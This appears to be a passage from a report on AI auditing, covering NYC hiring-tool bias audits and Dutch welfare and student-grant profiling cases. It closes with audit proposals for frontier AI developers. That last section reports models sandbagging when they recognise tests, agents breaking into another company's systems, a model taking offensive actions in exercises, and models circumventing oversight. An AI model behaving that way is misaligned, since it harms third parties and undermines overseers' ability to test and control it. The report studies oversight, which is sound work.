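The lower figure assumes that the tool rejected all 100, and the higher one that it selected them all. With the men's rate still at 30%, the women's impact ratio could be as low as 0.53. At the higher figure, women would have the highest rate, and the men's ratio would be 0.74. Gerchick and colleagues did a similar calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28%.

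An employer may rely on an audit that pools data from several users of the same tool, as long as the employer contributes any data it has. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. When there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data, as happened in 16% of the reports. Some of these audits used scores from a random number generator, which can't show how the tool treats people.

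**The wrong cut-off.** Scoring rates are based on the median, but few employers interview half their applicants. Suppose the New York office interviews only the 70 people with the highest scores:

| Cut-off | Men above it | Women above it | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score, as in the city's formula | 200 of 400 (50%) | 150 of 300 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Top 70 scores, as the employer uses the tool | 52 of 400 (13%) | 18 of 300 (6%) | 0.46 |

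The employer could publish the perfect ratio in the first row and comply with the law.

Auditors had trouble even with the basic formula. It divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits contained at least one that did. Auditors also disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

### What employers published

In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Wright, Muenster and colleagues report the results in *Null Compliance* (2024). Only 18 employers (5%) had posted an audit and 13 (3%) had posted a notice. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, the students found 14 audits and 12 notices. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the results are weaker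 evidence about employers such as warehouses and restaurants. The students also didn't apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent directly to applicants.

The study can't establish that 95% of these employers broke the law, because an employer without a published audit may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool is out of scope, or may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can't tell whether an employer has failed to comply or never had to. They also surveyed the employers, and 23 of the 26 that completed the survey said the law didn't apply to them.

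The published results looked good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the 13 distinct reports below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits they studied. These figures conflict less than they appear to, because one report can contain dozens of ratios and a single low one puts an audit among the 53%. The second study also covered more audits and another year.

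Employers may also be withholding their worst results. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down an audit with low ratios, although it may simply have stopped using the tool. They report that several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. An employer's lawyers could recommend this because the fine for a single continuing violation, at $1,500 a day, is at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. The law thus gives employers with biased tools more reason to withhold their audits than it gives employers with fair ones.

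Applicants got little from the audits that employers did publish. Students looking for the audits clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average and often found nothing. None of the reports explained its figures well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Applicants also couldn't learn from them whether the human alternative is any fairer.

### Who counts as an auditor

The best account of the auditors' side is *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), which is based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023. Some firms named in published audits declined to take part, so the interviews are better evidence of what can go wrong in these audits than of how often problems occur.

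The interviewees did four kinds of work. Some prepared companies for an audit by putting their data in order, and others calculated the ratios and wrote the report. Some also advised clients on reducing bias, and a few certified that somebody else had done an audit properly. Several did more than one of these. Two who prepared clients refused to call themselves auditors because they believed an auditor should assess and never advise. Others saw no conflict between advice and independence. One said a good audit was possible only after working closely with clients on their data.

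Whether an auditor can help an employer and still audit it independently depends on the kind of help, as it does for internal auditors. She can safely ask the employer to start recording applicants' sex, but if she recommends a new cut-off, someone else should calculate the next year's impact ratios.

The city's rules set few requirements for who can be an auditor. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, an auditor must have had no part in using, developing or distributing the tool. During the audit, the auditor must not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The rules require no licence, qualification or professional standard. Some employers had another of their own departments do the audit because they considered it independent enough.

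### Payment by the audited company

An employer chooses its auditor, pays the fee and can hire a different one next year. The independence rules don't treat that fee as a financial interest, since otherwise hardly anyone could do the work. But an auditor who insists on difficult data or reports a low impact ratio may lose the client. Two of the interviewees thought being paid for the audit could threaten independence.

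Fees for other work add to the pressure. Two interviewees said that wider services, such as advice on using AI responsibly, earned more than helping companies conduct an audit. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars financial auditors of listed US companies from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, but Local Law 144 has no list of prohibited services.

It is hard to tell how much payment has influenced the results. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that declared whether tools had "passed", even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. The auditor may be lenient, or its clients may have kept the failures to themselves, and the published reports would look the same either way. Wright and colleagues cite research showing that third-party auditors of industrial pollution have reported false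 data, but they could not determine whether anyone had done so here.

A public register of every audit, including the unfavourable ones, would help distinguish between these explanations. The city could also inspect a random sample of audits and repeat the calculations, which would give auditors a reason to consider more than the client's opinion. Groves and colleagues suggest a body to oversee AI auditors, like the PCAOB in financial auditing.

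### Getting the data

The law puts all its duties on employers, although vendors often hold the data. One interviewee described vendors as the only adversarial party in the process and said the auditors had to be aggressive to get what they needed. Others ran into confidentiality agreements between vendors and their customers.

Clients could be just as difficult. Some believed their tool couldn't be biased because they had never recorded anyone's sex or ethnicity. One client without data on sex assumed half its applicants were women, because about half the US population is. Auditors also described guessing applicants' ethnicity from their names, although the city's rules forbid inferred data. A wrong guess counts a person in the wrong group's rate, which can hide a real difference between groups.

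Even with complete data, the auditor has a lot of freedom to choose which of it to use. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, the rules let her exclude some historical data, such as a particular period, as long as she discloses the exclusion. An interviewee told Groves and colleagues that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". A reader would need the full list of applications to detect this, but the law requires only a summary.

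### The Comptroller's audit and the city's response

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and relied on complaints to find violations. But an applicant who never receives a notice usually doesn't know they have anything to complain about. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of the department's work on the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective".

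The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, as DLA Piper recounts. They then repeated one of the department's own checks. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. Nobody had yet established that each was a violation, but the gap is too large for borderline cases alone to explain. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

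The department agreed to most of the recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff to handle them and write down its procedures. Where appropriate, it will also interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools. This change could matter most, because a website can't show how much weight recruiters give to a ranking. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* advises employers to prepare for stronger enforcement, though DCI sells these bias audits and so benefits if employers follow that advice.

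The department appears to have become more active generally. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has more money, more staff and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who brought an enforcement-minded approach from the US Federal Trade Commission. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also orders research into how algorithmic tools affect employees. These steps could lead to better enforcement or a better law, but they don't change the formula or give it a pass mark.

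### Is a narrow audit a base to build on?

Defenders of the law can argue that the city could only have started with a modest audit. The auditor needs only the outcomes and the applicants' sex and ethnicity, not access to the model's internals. Employers get used to being audited, auditors gain experience, and lawmakers can tighten the requirements later. One interviewee called the law "the first pancake", meaning a poor first attempt that has to come before better ones.

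One interviewee said that audits had given clients a single document about their AI system, and that the clients had begun to think about using AI responsibly. An employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using hiring tools covered by the law for New York jobs. Gerchick and colleagues could identify the flaws in the audit method only because the law had made employers publish their results. Some proposals for stricter audits have come from firms that conduct them. NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024) quotes Jacob Metcalf, who worked on both 2024 studies, as saying "We now know more of the failure points".

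There is less evidence that employers got used to being audited. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers may have dropped their tools, and the search probably missed some reports, but it should have found more if audits had become a yearly habit. A narrow audit can also do harm if people mistake it for a thorough one. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group.

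The strongest objection is that nobody can say whether the law has reduced discrimination. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and many results may be missing, so the published ratios can't show a trend. Defenders of the law can therefore point to what researchers and auditors have learned from it, but they can't yet show that applicants have benefited.

The law's audit could be improved without making it much more expensive. Wright and colleagues would extend the law to every tool that scores or ranks applicants, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. This is closer to the EU's approach of regulating hiring tools by their purpose. Like Gerchick and colleagues, they also want audits to be collected in one central place. Without waiting for either change, the employer with the New York office can ask its auditor to use only data from its own applicants,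 calculate the ratio at the cut-off that decides who gets an interview, and show how far the missing data could change the result.

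## How audits have changed product decisions

New York City's law requires employers to publish their audits but lets them keep using a tool that scores badly. Elsewhere, organisations have changed or dropped AI products around the time of an audit, but the audit may not have been the reason. The organisation may have been reacting to a newspaper article, or may have decided a year earlier. In five cases, the public record is good enough to compare what an organisation decided with what it knew at the time.

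### Amsterdam stops a welfare algorithm

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model that would score each new welfare application and pick out those worth investigating, a choice caseworkers had made until then. Investigators can demand bank records and visit homes unannounced, and more than half of their investigations found no wrongdoing. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which carries an investigation by three news organisations, the city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year.

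The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. The council persuaded the city to use fewer variables and leave out age. The city went ahead with the experiment even though the council called for an end to it in March 2022, arguing that it affected people's fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

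The city's own bias test was the review that eventually mattered. The city's analysts had full access to the model, which they had built so that people could see how each characteristic affected the score. They had trained it on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 characteristics that did not include sex or nationality. They tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators then checked the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants.

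The city chose to compare what share of each group the model flagged wrongly. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a re-analysis by one of the news organisations, shows how much depends on that choice. These are its figures for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Who fares worse |
|---|---|---|---|
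| Share of the group that the model flags | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of the group that it flags wrongly (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| Share flagged among people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of the flags that are wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

Judging from the figures, about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in this data were worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. When groups differ like this, narrowing the gap on one measure can widen it on another, so a developer can often find a measure on which the model looks fair. Amsterdam chose its measure because wrongful investigations harm people and it wanted to spread that burden evenly.

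On that measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be affected as people with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

The analysts tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data. Among past cases worth investigating, they gave less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. They did the reverse for cases with nothing to investigate. This almost eliminated the gap by nationality. However, Lighthouse Reports found that the correction made the model less fair to full-time parents, a group the city had not checked.

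From June to August 2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others. It also led to more investigations, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed one. More than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people, so the model overestimated how many applications had problems. The city could have reduced the number of flags by raising the score needed to flag an application. Lighthouse Reports found no equally simple explanation for the reversed bias.

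Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for the city's social policy, stopped the pilot at the end of November 2023, although the project team had wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. According to the Pulitzer Center, he later told the council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him.

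The test probably caused this decision. No scandal about Smart Check had broken, and the news investigation appeared only in June 2025. The city had also promised in its Dutch Algorithm Register entry to decide after the pilot whether the new method was better for residents, so there was an agreed point at which to stop. But other factors made stopping easier. The Dutch government had resigned in 2021 over false fraud accusations against parents who received childcare benefits, and journalists had asked Amsterdam for Smart Check's code in January 2023. The model had also failed to reduce the number of investigations, so the city gave up little by dropping it, whereas a biased model that saved millions would have been harder to drop.

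Stopping Smart Check did not make the welfare checks fair, because the city went back to relying on caseworkers, whose bias it had measured. It has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the process. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thinks no correction could have saved the project, because he considers past behaviour an illegitimate basis for judging what a particular person will do.

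An auditor could have helped with Chen's question by making sure that caseworkers handled a comparable set of applications during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced caseworkers, which left the city with nothing to compare the model's results against, although the Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing the same applications. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports had to rely on the city to run the tests on the real data and return totals. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of altered numbers, but the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

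### The Dutch student grant checks

DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, gives more money to students who live away from their parents. In 2024 the basic grant in higher education was about €275 a month for these students and €110 for those living at home. From 2012 to June 2023 DUO used a risk score to find students who falsely claimed to have moved out. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) describes the score as a simple formula rather than machine learning. Students scored higher if they were young, lived near their parents or attended vocational training. The formula used a weight of 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational training and 0.8 for universities. DUO's staff then chose whom to investigate, usually with a home visit, and decided whether to demand repayment or impose a fine.

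In June 2023, journalists reported on 376 students whom lawyers had represented in appeals against DUO, 367 of whom had a migration background. The education minister immediately stopped the selection process and ordered random checks instead. The timeline in Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education* shows that the minister announced two outside investigations later, on 7 July, so press coverage rather than an audit ended the profiling. The ministry hired the accounting firm PwC, and DUO hired Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit.

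DUO gave the auditors its records, but these didn't include students' origins. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, later supplied totals by origin for more than 300,000 students. These totals showed that the formula was twice as likely to rate students as high risk if they had a non-European migration background than if they were of Dutch origin. Staff then selected students with a non-European migration background for home visits about six times as often. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024), these students were 1.8 times as likely to be selected even among those the formula rated low risk. An audit of the formula alone would have missed how much the staff's choices added to the disparity.

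The investigation found no sign that individual officials had discriminated deliberately. The Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science's *Studiefinanciering* (2024), a letter to parliament, notes that bias can also come from work instructions, such as the rule that staff should not visit student houses. If fewer students with a migration background lived in student houses, that rule would have led to more visits to those students. Algorithm Audit found that DUO recorded more violations among students with a non-European background mainly because it inspected them too often.

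Random checks from 2014 and 2017 made it possible to test whether the formula worked. Age and type of education did not predict misuse well enough to justify their use. Students' distance from their parents seemed to have some predictive value, but only for certain distances and only for students in higher education.

The government responded to these findings with an apology in March 2024. In October a court threw out DUO's evidence against one student because the agency had obtained it through discriminatory selection. In November the minister decided to reverse every fine and repayment demand that resulted from the old process between 2012 and June 2023. This covered about 10,000 students, at a cost of €61 million. The minister wrote that nothing justified the discrimination, partly because DUO had neither based the process on validated research nor evaluated it properly, and that the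 decisions would therefore probably fail in court. That argument came from the audits, although the court ruling made it harder to reject. The minister accepted that some students who had cheated would also get their money back.

Costs have continued to rise. In April 2026 the Dutch government accepted liability for damages, according to the Ministry of Education, Culture and Science's *Studiefinanciering* (2026). It will offer €2,000 plus interest to students who had to pay, and €500 to about 12,000 students whom inspectors visited without taking further action. It expects the scheme to cost €80 million, about half of it for administration, and to run until 2030.

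Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool*, asked whether an auditor could have spotted the problem without data on origin. Their program sorts people into groups that a system treats differently, without being told which groups to look for. Applied to 214,599 students from 2014, it produced three groups:

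| Group | Students | Rated high risk | Estimated share with a non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly university students living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mostly students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More vocational students, living closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The result is less impressive than it looks. The program sorted students by the same three characteristics that the formula used, so it was bound to find that vocational students who lived near their parents scored higher. The useful step was comparing the groups with the national statistics, which the program cannot do by itself. Still, a list of the groups that a system treats most harshly would give an auditor a good reason to ask who belongs to them. Several of the researchers worked for Algorithm Audit, which offers the program for free.

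### Twitter's image cropping

In 2018 Twitter began cropping photos that were too large for a user's timeline with a model that predicted which part of a photo people would look at first. In September 2020 users posted tall images with a white person at one end and a Black person at the other, and the preview often showed the white face. Twitter replied that its tests before launch had found no racial or gender bias, but in October it said it would rely less on automatic cropping and give users more control. It began testing uncropped photos in March 2021 and introduced them widely that May.

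Later in May, Twitter published a study by three of its researchers, Kyra Yee, Uthaipon Tantipongpipat and Shubhanshu Mishra, who had full access to the model. They paired photos of celebrities of different sexes and races at random and recorded which face the model favoured. An unbiased model would favour each group half the time. The researchers found an 8% difference from parity in favour of women over men, and 4% in favour of white people over Black people. The difference was 7% between white and Black women and 2% between white and Black men. They concluded that people should decide how to crop their own photos.

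Public complaints and Twitter's plan therefore came before the published audit. The researchers may have influenced the new design while still working on the audit, but the dates cannot show this. Their clearest contribution was an argument against retraining the model to close the gaps, because even a model with equal rates would sometimes crop a photo in a way that demeaned the person in it, and the user would still have no say in the crop.

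Twitter also released the code and offered prizes to outsiders who found further problems. In August 2021 the winner showed that the model preferred faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. The published study had not tested for age or weight. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, the company dismissed most of the team responsible for such studies.

### HireVue and pymetrics

HireVue sells software that scores recorded job interviews, and the scoring once took facial expressions into account. In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the company. HireVue says it stopped building facial analysis into new assessments in early 2020 because its analysis of what applicants said had improved, and analysing their faces added little. Its chief executive also acknowledged that the feature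 was not worth the public concern.

In January 2021, HireVue announced that it had dropped facial analysis and released the results of an audit by ORCAA, a firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. The audit does not appear to have prompted the removal, though announcing the two together could give that impression. ORCAA's report did not examine facial analysis, and it dates from December 2020, months after HireVue says it made the decision. HireVue had hired ORCAA to review ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. The auditors mainly asked applicants, employers and others with an interest in the assessments what could go wrong, for instance whether the software might misjudge people with accents.

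HireVue publicised an audit's conclusion that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, objected in 2021 that this made a narrow audit sound like approval of the whole company. He also criticised HireVue for restricting how people could use the report. The report's title did say that it covered ready-made assessments. But few people who read the announcement would have downloaded the report, so the auditor's contract should have required the announcement to state the same limits.

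The audit of pymetrics gave readers much more to check. Pymetrics had applicants play short computer games and compared the results with those of a client's successful employees. Before releasing a model to a client, the company tested it against the four-fifths rule for sex and ethnicity. In 2021 Christo Wilson and colleagues at Northeastern University published what they called a cooperative audit of this process. Pymetrics gave them source code, documents and data, and paid the university through a grant. The researchers had secured the right to publish whatever they found.

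Pymetrics' auditors examined whether the code carried out the fairness test correctly, whether the models used applicants' sex or ethnicity directly, and whether an employee could bypass the test by mistake or on purpose. Pymetrics passed, with some recommendations for improvement, so it had no reason to withdraw the product. The audit mainly gave the company evidence for a claim it already made.

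The audit did not establish whether the games identified good employees. A model could meet the four-fifths rule and still reject people for reasons unrelated to the job. The researchers were open about this limit, but a client who heard only that pymetrics had passed an independent audit might not have known about it. Several pymetrics employees also co-authored the paper. This is a reasonable way to credit the people who explained the system, but it makes it harder for outsiders to see where the company's work ended and the audit began. The right to publish reduces the concern about payment but not the concern about scope, because both sides had agreed on the questions beforehand.

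### What an audit changed at AstraZeneca

An audit can also influence how a company makes decisions without changing any particular product. Jakob Mökander and Luciano Floridi studied this in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2023), for which they followed the drug company AstraZeneca for 12 months. An ethics-based audit checks whether an organisation's conduct matches principles it has adopted. AstraZeneca had published principles for the ethical use of data and AI in 2020, and an outside firm audited it against them at the end of 2021.

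Most of the difficulties would have been familiar to any internal auditor. Departments that managed themselves had to agree on common standards. Someone had to decide which systems counted as AI, because staff could not apply the rules, and auditors could not check them, without knowing what the rules covered. The company also had to explain the changes to staff and find a way to measure any improvement.

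Around the same time, AstraZeneca wrote practical guidance for its teams, set up an internal advisory service and created a board to settle difficult cases. These measures were part of the same programme as the audit, so they can't all be credited to it. The study includes no example of a product that the audit stopped. It is better evidence that preparing for an audit forces a company to decide who is responsible for what. AstraZeneca also funded Mökander's studentship, and the study covers only this one company, which volunteered and was probably more interested in governance than most.

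### Warnings that changed nothing

DUO had many chances to find its problem earlier. Amnesty International reports that between 2010 and 2023 the agency did not properly investigate several credible warnings, including some from its own employees. One lawyer asked for the risk profile to learn why DUO had picked his client, but never heard back. DutchNews' *Student finance body ignored signs of ethnic profiling* (2023) reports that DUO told journalists it had never received an official complaint about discriminatory methods, although one student had filed a complaint in 2021.

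Part of the problem was that none of these warnings was an audit. A complaint about a home visit could be settled by deciding whether that student lived at the address, and nobody was responsible for checking whether the complaints formed a pattern. DUO carried out random checks in 2014 and 2017, but nobody used the results to evaluate the formula properly until after the scandal. An internal auditor with access to those results could have shown years earlier, without any data on ethnicity, that two of the three criteria did not work.

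Amsterdam's Participation Council formally objected before launch, questioning whether the city should score applicants at all, but the city overruled it. The project team could not settle that question by adjusting the model, but it could and did respond to a measured gap between nationalities. Auditors face an awkward choice, because a narrow finding is easier to act on but may lead an organisation to fix one flaw in a system that should not exist.

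The same disagreement has returned at DUO. In June 2026 a state commission advised the Dutch government to stop using data-driven profiling and rely on random checks or inspections without prior filtering. DUO is developing a new risk model anyway. The minister has promised an independent audit before the model is used, according to Delta's *Commission*, an article on Delft University of Technology's news site. For now, DUO selects students at random. The Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science's *Stand van de Uitvoering* (2026) reports that the agency has also tried asking randomly chosen students for a document such as a rental contract, and that many sent one.

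The new model's auditors will have to deal with data shaped by the old one. The ministry says that DUO doesn't have enough clean data on past checks to validate a model. Records from before 2023 reflect whom DUO chose to suspect as well as who broke the rules, so a model trained on them could learn the same bias. The random checks since then should be more useful. If there are still too few of them, the auditors may have to say that nobody can yet show whether the model is fair, and the minister would then have to decide whether to wait.

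Similar decisions inside private companies are much harder to trace. In EY's 2026 survey, companies reported that formal reviews had changed some decisions about deploying AI. But a survey cannot show which products changed, or whether the companies would have changed them anyway.

### When an audit is likely to matter

Timing made the biggest difference to the cost of acting on an audit. Amsterdam estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check and €35,000 on Deloitte by the time it stopped the project after a three-month pilot. The Dutch government expects to spend about €141 million on refunds, damages and administration for DUO's student grant checks, which ran nationwide for 11 years. The systems differed greatly in size, so the difference between these figures does not show how much an early audit saves. But by 2023, an audit could no longer prevent the fines DUO had already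 imposed on students.

Early tests can also miss problems. Smart Check looked fair after reweighting but failed on real applications a few months later, and Twitter had found no bias in its tests before launch. Organisations therefore need to decide again after a limited launch whether to continue, and to write down beforehand which results would stop the product.

A specific finding helped because it was harder to answer with a vague promise. For example, a training course is a more plausible response to a general concern about fairness than to the finding that "women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged". The evidence that specific findings work better is mixed, though. Journalists got DUO's profiling stopped with figures from a few hundred court cases, which could not establish how the whole system worked. Public embarrassment can make up for weak evidence, but an internal auditor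 cannot count on it, so she needs stronger evidence than a journalist does.

In both Dutch cases, the person who stopped the system had authority over it and would have had to defend it in public. Smart Check's own team would have continued in good faith, since its members thought they could fix the model. If the test results had gone only to them, the pilot would probably have gone on for another year.

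Publication mattered more for what happened afterwards. The reports sent to the Dutch parliament gave students, courts and ministers the same findings, and Amsterdam's openness let outsiders discover the effect on parents. Amsterdam had already decided to stop before it published, so publication did not cause that decision. Companies can also publish selectively, as the HireVue case shows, and the prospect of publication may discourage some from asking difficult questions.

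These conditions are based on very few, atypical cases. Companies don't publish most of their internal audits. The public may never learn about a product that an audit stopped before launch, and managers who ignore an audit have good reason to keep it private. Known cases therefore tend to involve a scandal, a public body that must disclose its records, or a company that expected the audit to make it look good. Nobody can calculate from these cases how often audits change products, or tell whether the usual effect is larger or smaller than it appears.

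An organisation can check with little effort whether an audit changed decisions about its own products. Before each audit, managers write down what they intend to do with the system and when. Afterwards, the auditor records what the managers did and why. If the employer with the ranking tool had already planned to limit recruiters' caseloads, the audit committee would see this in the managers' note and would not credit the auditor with the change.

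## Auditing inside the companies that build the most capable models

The auditor of a tool that ranks job applicants checks whether the employer treats them fairly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the few other companies that build the most capable AI models are known in the field as frontier developers. Their models could cause harm, for example by assisting cyberattacks or carrying them out. An auditor at one of these companies still needs criteria, evidence and a board that will listen, but all three are harder to get.

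### Why these audits are harder

The worst harms are rare, and a sample reveals little about rare events. To be 95% confident that a model does something dangerous in fewer than one run in 10,000, an auditor would need to see about 30,000 runs with no cases. A developer may launch 30,000 agents for one experiment, and if the true rate were one in 10,000, about three of them would do something dangerous.

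Models can also do harm before their release. Staff use unreleased models to write code and run experiments, sometimes with wider access to the company's systems than any customer has. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. The model mainly involved was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to OpenAI's technical report. An audit of only OpenAI's products would not have covered that model.

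Frontier developers often change their models, filters and instructions, so an auditor who takes eight weeks may report on a system that is no longer in use. She also has few settled criteria. For hiring tools she can use the four-fifths rule, but there is no agreed limit on how much a model may help with a cyberattack, so developers mostly set their own.

A capable model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it. It might follow the rules more carefully than usual, or hide an ability by deliberately performing badly (sandbagging). An auditor can look for this by changing the cues about whether the model is being tested. After several incidents in cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer to its model Claude Mythos 5 that it was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions, so mistaking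 the situation for a simulation can't fully explain what it did.

### Schuett's case for internal audit

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett argues that dangerous abilities can emerge without anyone noticing, that developers struggle to stop a released model from causing harm, and that they did not seem to follow established practice in managing risk. An internal audit team, the third of the three lines, could find risk controls that don't work. It could also give the board a more accurate picture than managers do, and staff with concerns would have a contact outside their own management. When Schuett wrote, no frontier developer seemed to have such a team.

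Much of this work would not require solving open research problems. Suppose a developer's policy is that no employee may use a new model until it has passed certain tests. The auditor lists every model that staff began using in the past year and compares the date each was first accessed with the date of its test results. If staff got access to a model three days before its results came in, she has a finding, and she doesn't need to know whether the tests were any good.

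Schuett also notes that internal audit slows decisions, that senior managers can gain control of it, and that it helps only if the auditors can recognise bad practice. The last limit is probably the most serious, because a person who can judge whether a test for sandbagging works could earn far more by designing such tests for the same company. His article does not cover how a developer should set up the audit team or what the team would do each day.

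*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) examines the scope, staffing and frequency of internal audits, and auditors' access to technical information. Staffing involves a trade-off between secrecy and independence. Outside auditors depend less on the company than employees, whose careers are tied to it, but showing them trade secrets increases the risk of a leak. A developer could have its own auditors examine the most sensitive material and hire outsiders to check their work.

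### What the rules ask for

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring internal audit. The code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to make someone, such as a head of internal audit, responsible for giving the board assurance about how it handles the most serious risks. An internal audit team or an equivalent supports that person, along with outside assurance where appropriate. The words "or an equivalent" and "where appropriate" give the company a lot of discretion over these arrangements.

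The code also commits signatories to having independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models. A company can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it looks for qualified evaluators and can't find any. An auditor could check a company's claim that it found no qualified evaluators by asking whom it approached, when, and on what terms.

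California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, relies on publication instead. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The framework must cover how they use outside assessors, and a report on each new model must disclose how far outsiders were involved. A developer could truthfully report that no outsiders took part. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement.

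SB 53 covers models that only the company's staff use. Developers must assess the risk that such a model gets around their oversight, and must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of internal use. OpenAI applies the processes in its governance framework to covered models it has released, and "in some cases" to internal ones where the risk is that a model circumvents oversight. An auditor would start by requesting a list of the internal models that fall outside those cases and asking who made that decision.

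New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with the usual 15 days in California, and an office within the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Like California's law, the Act doesn't require an annual independent audit. In both states, the auditor's main legal criterion is therefore a document the developer wrote. She can check whether the company did what it committed to in that document, but she has little legal basis for objecting that the commitments are too weak.

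### AVERI's four levels of assurance

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, has proposed a much more demanding kind of audit. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which AVERI published with researchers from many other organisations in January 2026, describes audits in which outside auditors use confidential information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to judge its practices against standards. The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit justifies.

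| Level | Duration | Main access | What auditors could detect | What they could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Outputs from several versions of a system, with and without its filters; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests | Differences between documents and practice; anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
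| 2, moderate | Months | Part of the model's internals; decision records; past incidents; staff in several departments | Careless practice; selective reporting of good test results | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access to every model, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
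| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records from the hardware, unannounced inspections and several separate audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

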